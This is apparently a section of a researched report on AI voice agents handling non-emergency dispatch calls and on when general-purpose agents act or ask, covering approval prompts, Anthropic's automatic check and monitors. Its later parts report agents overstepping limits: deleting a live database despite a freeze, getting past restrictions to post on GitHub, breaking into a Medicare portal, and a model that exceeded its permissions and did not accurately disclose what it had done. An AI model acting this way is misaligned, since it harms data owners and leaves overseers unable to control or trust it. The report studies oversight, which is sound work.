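The calls that agents take over from dispatchers are short. In Sparks the agent took about 1,500 calls totalling 50 hours, or about two minutes each. Craighead County's dispatchers report that their agent saved them 70 hours. If that covers the same period as the nearly 5,000 calls it took, each call it handled alone would otherwise have taken them about a minute and a half. Having fewer of these calls is still a real relief for dispatchers who also work a radio channel, as they do in Sparks.

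It is less clear whether people with emergencies get help sooner. Norfolk's manager, Steven Summerlin, expects that they eventually will, but gave WTKR no data on response times. In San Diego, Figueroa reports that the hold time fell from 211 seconds to 128 in a year. That compares only one period from each year, and the sheriff was also setting up a team of ten to answer the line from home, so the drop may not be due to the software.

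### What makes the agent hand over

A caller with a real emergency sometimes rings the wrong number, or doesn't realise how serious the situation is. Every voice agent therefore needs a rule for passing the call to a person.

In Craighead County, words such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" trigger the transfer. Such a rule is fast and easy for staff to check. But it would presumably also transfer a caller who asks whether a fire ban is in force, and it would miss a man who says his wife's face has gone crooked and she is talking nonsense, which are signs of a stroke.

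The county's best-documented failure came in the agent's early days, when it directed some people who reported car crashes to file a report online. Many police forces handle minor crashes that way, but in Craighead County an officer goes to every crash. The agent had apparently understood the callers but applied the wrong local rule. Taylor does not say how many callers it misdirected or whether anyone was hurt.

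Sparks tried to prevent such errors by having its dispatchers help write the transfer rules, then testing the rules for four months. Dispatchers know things that a vendor in another state may not, such as that a crash always needs an officer. Even so, test calls can only cover situations that somebody thought of.

Other centres transfer calls when in doubt. San Diego's agent sends unclear calls to the dispatchers' queue, and the director of the Salt Lake centre says its agent will be "very sensitive" to anything that sounds like an emergency. Norfolk transfers calls that need police or firefighters, and callers can also get a person by asking for one (WVTF, *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?*, 2026). This option catches some errors that the software cannot detect, but only if callers know about it and can speak clearly enough to use it.

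A transfer can also come too late. When a reporter asked the agent in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, how fast it could connect a caller, it replied that this depended on call volume and promised a dispatcher "as soon as I know what you're calling about" (TMJ4, *Residents weigh benefits and concerns of AI assistant for non-emergency calls*). That condition is reasonable for a call about a parking ticket, but a caller who is out of breath or whose language the software recognises poorly could face several more questions before reaching a dispatcher. EENA, the European Emergency Number Association, tested AI tools with emergency centres and recommended designing them for the low audio quality of emergency calls.

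### The crash filter in New Orleans

New Orleans has used an automated voice on 911 itself since the autumn of 2023. In August 2026 a newspaper reported that software was replacing the city's call takers, and other media repeated the claim. OPCD, the agency that runs the centre, corrected it in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), which also sets out the rule for using the automated voice in unusual detail.

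The software answers only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the call to the queue for a human. If the caller says yes, the software tells them that responders know about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have something to add. Otherwise they may hang up.

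One rush-hour accident can bring in hundreds of calls, and as the vendor Carbyne told Government Technology, someone calling about a heart attack then has to wait behind them. The filter deals with this problem. According to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, the software now takes 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash.

The rule suits an emergency better than a list of trigger words because a caller who is silent, confused or on a bad line still reaches a person. The software also answers only when no person could, so it delays few callers who would otherwise have got through.

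It can still go wrong when a caller truthfully says yes. For example, a driver who saw a passenger thrown into a ditch beside the crash may assume that the responders know, and hang up. The agency says it audited every call during the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly", but it has not published the number of calls or its definition of "properly", so the audit does not establish an upper limit on how often this happens.

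### Comparing the errors

These systems can fail when a dispatcher ignores a correct alert, when a software agent keeps a call that needs a person, or when it hands over a call that doesn't need one.

An ignored alert leaves the patient roughly where he would have been without the software. The 22 arrests that Copenhagen's dispatchers missed with an alert on the screen were lost opportunities, but the software did not cause the dispatchers to miss them. A needless transfer also does little harm, since a dispatcher spends only a couple of minutes on a call that staff would have answered anyway a year earlier. When the agent keeps a call it should have transferred, it does new harm, because a person answering might have sent help.

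Designers should therefore accept many needless transfers to avoid one wrongly kept call. Take an invented centre with 1,000 non-emergency calls a day, of which ten are really emergencies:

| Setting | Emergencies passed on | Other calls passed on | Calls the agent keeps | Emergencies kept by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 60% | 40% | One every ten days |
| Relaxed | 90% | 30% | 69% | One a day |

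At two minutes a call, the relaxed setting saves the dispatchers about ten more hours a day, but it also leaves about 330 more emergencies a year with the agent instead of passing them to a dispatcher. Some of those callers would ring 911 when they realised nobody was coming, but others would be unable to. A centre that publishes only the share of calls its agent handles would report the relaxed setting as the better one, so the percentages from San Diego, Norfolk and Craighead County cannot be read as a ranking.

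However, the agents should be compared with the old queue, and that comparison favours them. Before, all ten emergency callers might have waited on hold, for three and a half minutes if the line was as slow as San Diego's had been. An agent that answers immediately and passes nine or ten of them to the emergency queue within half a minute could reduce the total delay, even if it fails one of them. None of the centres has published the figures needed to check this.

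Dispatchers notice a needless transfer as soon as they pick up, and will probably complain. They never hear the calls that the agent closes, so they don't notice when it should have transferred one. Staff complaints will therefore tend to push the settings towards fewer transfers, which is riskier.

Someone has to look deliberately for calls that the agent handled itself but should have passed to a person. In Anoka County, staff read the agent's transcripts and check the details, and at Lake County's centre in Indiana, a staff member checks the agent's work. The Lake County agent took more than 35,000 calls in six months, about 190 a day. If each call lasts two minutes, listening to all of them would take more than six hours a day, so a centre of that size will probably rely on transcripts or samples. It could also search for callers who rang 911 soon after their call with the agent ended.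 Copenhagen could count its missed cardiac arrests only because Denmark keeps a register of cardiac arrests to compare with the calls.

### Rules for the software

The EU's AI Act lists software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls as high-risk, as EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists duties for such systems, including risk management, control of the data, human oversight and registration in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

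The amendments did not postpone the act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the software vendor RAYVN. These rules generally require software that talks to people to make clear that it is not human. An agent on a non-emergency line may also count as high-risk, because deciding whether to transfer a call involves classifying it as an emergency or not. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026, but they are not binding.

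American centres have advice but no comparable law. NTIA's federal fact sheet *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls AI "a decision-support tool" and presents case studies, including call triage. *AI Resources for ECCs and Public Safety Telecommunicators*, from the professional association APCO International, directs staff to articles and webinars. Two professors at Tulane University told IBTimes UK that no city or national policy deals specifically with AI in emergency response. Local law can fill part of the gap, but Seattle has not assessed its fire department's software under its surveillance ordinance.

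The European rules will require human oversight, which means different things for software that alerts dispatchers and for voice agents that handle calls. Copenhagen's dispatchers could follow or ignore any alert, and the difficulty was getting them to act on the good ones. When a voice agent ends a call by itself, nobody is there to overrule it, and checking the transcript the next morning is too late for a caller who needed an ambulance.

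## Language-model agents that act without asking or ask too often, 2025 to 2026

A voice agent on a non-emergency line has few choices, such as keeping a call or passing it to a dispatcher, but the general-purpose agents of 2025 and 2026 can do much of what a person does at a computer. They connect a language model, a program trained on a huge collection of writing to produce text, to tools for running commands, changing files, searching the web and sending messages. Such an agent could read incident reports and dispatch ambulances, but most of the evidence on when these agents act and when they ask comes from people who use them to write software.

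*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers of Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, had built. Nearly half of the actions were for software engineering. One small group consisted of responding to fire emergencies and giving fire safety information. Claude estimated the risk of each group on a scale from 1 to 10 and gave this one 3.6, the same score as repairing faults on live websites. Anthropic cannot tell which actions were simulations, so the group may not include any responses to real fires.

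### How agents and users divide decisions

The simplest method is a written instruction, such as "show me every change before you make it". The model reads it along with the rest of the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

An *approval prompt* is a request for the user's permission to take one action. The software around the model blocks the action until the user agrees. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked before every command and every file change. Users can reduce the prompts by listing actions that the agent may take without asking.

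Anthropic introduced an automatic check as an alternative on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. The agent may freely read and search files, because that changes nothing, and edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review and undo those edits. A second language model checks every other action before it happens. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and judges whether the user has authorised the action. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might otherwise persuade it to approve something dangerous.

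The check has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
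| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. If one action in 1,000 oversteps (an invented figure), then in 10,000 actions the second stage lets through one more overstep and prevents about 800 needless blocks. The second stage is therefore worth using only if an average overstep does less harm than 800 needless blocks.

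In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. When a user said "clean up the PR", for example, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could happen at a fire if software treated a commander's approval of one evacuation as approval of the next.

Claude can also stop on its own to ask a question. In half a million Claude Code sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35 per cent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11 per cent were requests for approval or confirmation. Claude itself assigned these categories. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

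### No price on waiting

None of the methods above needs the figures Friday's planner used, such as the user's likely reply time and the harm a delay would cause. An approval prompt is the plain H strategy, in which the agent asks and waits. Anthropic does not mention a time-out in its accounts of the automatic check.

The check has a limit based on the number of blocked actions rather than minutes. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to approval prompts, or ends the process if no user is connected. At the measured rate of needless blocks, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, so the limit mainly catches an agent that keeps trying something it should not do.

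That suits programming, where a needless block means one more attempt, but it would work badly for an ambulance call. The check mainly targets irreversible and destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's own systems, and an ambulance call is both irreversible and aimed outside. The procedure weighs the danger of acting against what the user has authorised, but does not account for the danger of doing nothing. If the woman on the kitchen floor had an agent of this kind, its call might be blocked. If it then found no safer route, it might ask her what to do, even though she could not answer.

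A language model can account for delay differently, by reading that a patient has stopped breathing and responding to that. It can also handle situations that nobody listed in advance, whereas Friday's planner covered only 2,800 states. However, designers cannot look up when the model will stop waiting. Friday's users could forbid an action and have the planner remove every path that led to it, but a written instruction does not guarantee that a language model will avoid the action.

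### A deleted database and a public post

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build programs by describing what they want. The project was under a freeze, so the agent was not allowed to change anything. It also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

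Lemkin found out after the deletion and questioned the agent, which replied that it had panicked and broken his instructions, and that he could not restore the data. He then restored it by hand. The agent's confession is also unreliable evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model generates an account of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claims.

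Replit's chief executive offered a refund and announced changes. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its data-restore function, and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit the damage from an agent that ignores instructions, so they help even if the next model follows instructions no better.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which two instructions conflicted. OpenAI was testing an internal model that could work for very long periods, and its task was to speed up the training of a small language model for a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the benchmark's rules, participants were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. After an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions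 that should have kept it from outside websites and posted its results on GitHub.

OpenAI does not say exactly when a person noticed, but says it closed the submission quickly. The user could reverse the action and did so promptly, but other participants had already seen the submission, and six later record entries cite it. When a user's prohibition conflicted with a requirement, Friday always followed the prohibition. An emergency agent would also need a rule for conflicting instructions, because a commander's order may contradict the written procedure the agent has just read.

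OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It had found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, so it trained this one to keep following them. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would refuse. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, though it published no rates. The monitor's first version interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

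### Agents that nobody was watching

In an Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending was out of its users' sight for longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

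The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and no person seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using a public address for reporting security problems. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

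OpenAI's staff could not tell whether anyone had read the message, just as an agent that emails its user cannot. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay in notifying his government. Australia had launched an investigation, which he said would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case strengthened its plans for a law on AI safety in 2027.

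An agent can keep running long after a monitoring system detects a problem. On 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, another OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training run that should have been offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. An emergency agent that sends crews to the wrong place could do all its harm in that time.

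Later that month OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its October release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The reports give no rates and describe no single incident, so the decision is better evidence of OpenAI's concern than of how often the model overstepped.

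OpenAI's explanation is more informative. The same model was less prone to what the company calls "model laziness", in which a model gives up before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Emergency agents need persistence too. If a call to one ambulance station fails, the agent should try the next. But it should try to get past a closed road only if nobody closed it deliberately, and it may not know whether anyone did.

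The two aims do not always conflict. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covers a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI says the model solves far more command-line problems than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, and is also more likely to stay within scope, though the article gives no figure for the claim about scope.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting them off from the internet. Like Replit's separate databases, cutting off internet access blocks some unwanted actions instead of relying on the model to avoid them. Designers of emergency agents can do this only in part, because an agent with no outside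 connection cannot call anyone.

### Approval without reading

One possible response to such cases is to have an agent ask before every step. Claude Code did roughly that by default, and users accepted 93 per cent of its approval prompts according to Anthropic's account of how it built the automatic check, or 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

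A high approval rate does not prove that people stopped reading. If only one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9 per cent of prompts. The users with the high approval rate also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, which is a better clue to whether they were reading. They evidently had opinions about the work, although a user may reject a sound plan because he prefers another.

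Anthropic also ran an experiment. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic then ran the automatic check on the same commands, and its published totals give the following counts:

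| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the software stopped 89 per cent. As their attention faded, the testers went from refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session to only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts would therefore help, but not enough, because the testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

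Having a person also check the commands that the software allowed would have raised the total in this experiment only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the software blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they seem to have had trouble with the same cases as the software.

The result would have been worse if the software had referred its 937 suspicious commands to the testers instead of blocking them. Had the testers answered as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 137. People would probably pay more attention to a rare prompt with a warning than to the fiftieth routine one, but the experiment did not test this. Whether they do is the most important thing to find out for an emergency agent that refers its riskiest decisions to a commander.

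The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because the project was not theirs and nothing could go wrong. The article also does not report how many harmless commands they refused, so the comparison covers only the error of approving harmful ones. The result is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often they fail when the user's own database is at risk.

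Evidence from real use shows a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. A language model graded the sessions, which came only from customers who had agreed to share their data. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

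Simon Willison, who blogs about software, accepts that constant confirmation tires people and does not make them safe. He points out that the automatic check still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. An emergency agent that reads messages from the public would face the same danger. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, all failed against three Anthropic models with the check switched on. However, the attackers had tuned them on an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would practise on the model in use.

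Anthropic sells the product, collected or commissioned all of these measurements, and had a commercial reason to remove the prompts. It made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier article, Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for users who examine every action carefully. That is consistent with the experiment if such users exist, but the testers' results suggest that many people who think they are careful are not.

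### Watching instead of approving

Many users had already stopped approving each step. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules permitting certain commands without approval, and many of these rules permitted nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval prompts switched off.

In Anthropic's autonomy study, from February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent, Claude, work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent.

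The rise in interruptions need not mean that experienced users pay closer attention. An agent that stops for approval at each step gives its user little to interrupt, and experienced users run a larger share of their sessions without approvals. If all interruptions came in those sessions, and all sessions had the same number of turns, beginners would have interrupted a quarter of the turns in them (5 out of 20) and experienced users slightly less (9 out of 40). The first assumption is too extreme to be true, but the calculation shows how the overall rate could rise without closer attention.

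The experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by publication had to average about five a day. They may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

Unlike approval, monitoring works only if a person has time to interrupt. Half of Claude's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Users can interrupt slow or misguided work, and 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, but nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes a second. A commander could safely monitor an agent that moves crews between streets, because a crew can turn around, but should approve an order to enter a building before the agent gives it.

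The rejection rates, 3 per cent for single actions and 39 per cent for plans, suggest that a commander should be asked to approve plans rather than each action. He can judge a plan to clear the eastern streets first, but not the forty separate messages to crews that follow from it, and by the fortieth he would probably be approving them without reading. In the HAC-ER games the commander had at most about 25 assignments to check per game, too few to reveal this problem.

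### Whether models ask when they should

All of these methods except the model's own questions require somebody to decide beforehand which actions are risky. A model that recognised gaps in its instructions could ask about those and act on the rest. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) tries to build this skill separately by training a small classifier to detect when a request for code is too vague and a second small model to write questions about what is missing. The user may answer only some of them, and the classifier then rereads the whole exchange to judge again whether the request is clear. This resembles the permission tree of the Electric Elves but improves on it by asking the user for the missing fact, whereas Friday asked its user to make the decision.

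*CLEAT* (2026) trains the agent itself to ask. In tests on IN3, a collection of vague and complete instructions, the trained agent asked before answering in 85.6 per cent of the vague cases, the highest rate of any method compared, and went ahead without asking in about one in seven. An agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on this measure, so the paper also reports how often the agent was right about whether to ask across both kinds of instruction, which was 83.95 per cent, again the highest. If half of the instructions were vague, the agent asked needlessly on about 18 per cent of the complete ones, and more often if most were vague.

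What an agent asks matters as well as whether it asks. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method that looked for disagreement between several draft programs asked many unnecessary ones. CONTRA writes a program for each possible answer to a question and compares how the programs behave. If they behave alike, the agent does not ask, because the answer would make no difference. In a test with agents built on four models from 2025 and 2026, this method gave the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions on every model.

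The same test would be useful in a dispatch centre. In a hypothetical case, an agent does not know whether a casualty is at the north or south gate of a park. If a crew can reach both gates by the same road, the agent should send the crew and ask later. If going to the wrong gate would delay the crew by four minutes and asking would take half a minute, the agent should ask first only when the chance of choosing the wrong gate is above one in eight. CONTRA's comparison finds questions that could change the result, but does not weigh them against the delay of asking, which is rarely worth calculating in programming.

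*ClarEval* (2026) makes its test cases by removing information from clear programming problems in three ways, then tells the agent to ask if anything important is missing. Researchers therefore know exactly what the agent should have asked about. The instruction to ask also makes the task easier than ordinary work, where nobody reminds the agent that its instructions may have gaps.

In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent must build a whole program from a client's incomplete requirements. Another language model plays the client and has the complete requirements. A supervising model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. *SWE-Clar* scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the finished program, to show whether a failure came from asking badly or building badly.

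A client like this always replies, and the supervising model is meant to catch any wrong answer. This makes comparisons between agents fair, but it again assumes a prompt answer, an assumption that Scerri and colleagues criticised in 2002. An agent trained only with such clients gets no practice in deciding when to stop waiting. For emergencies, some simulated users would have to answer late, answer wrongly, or not answer at all, and the score would have to fall with every minute the agent spent asking.
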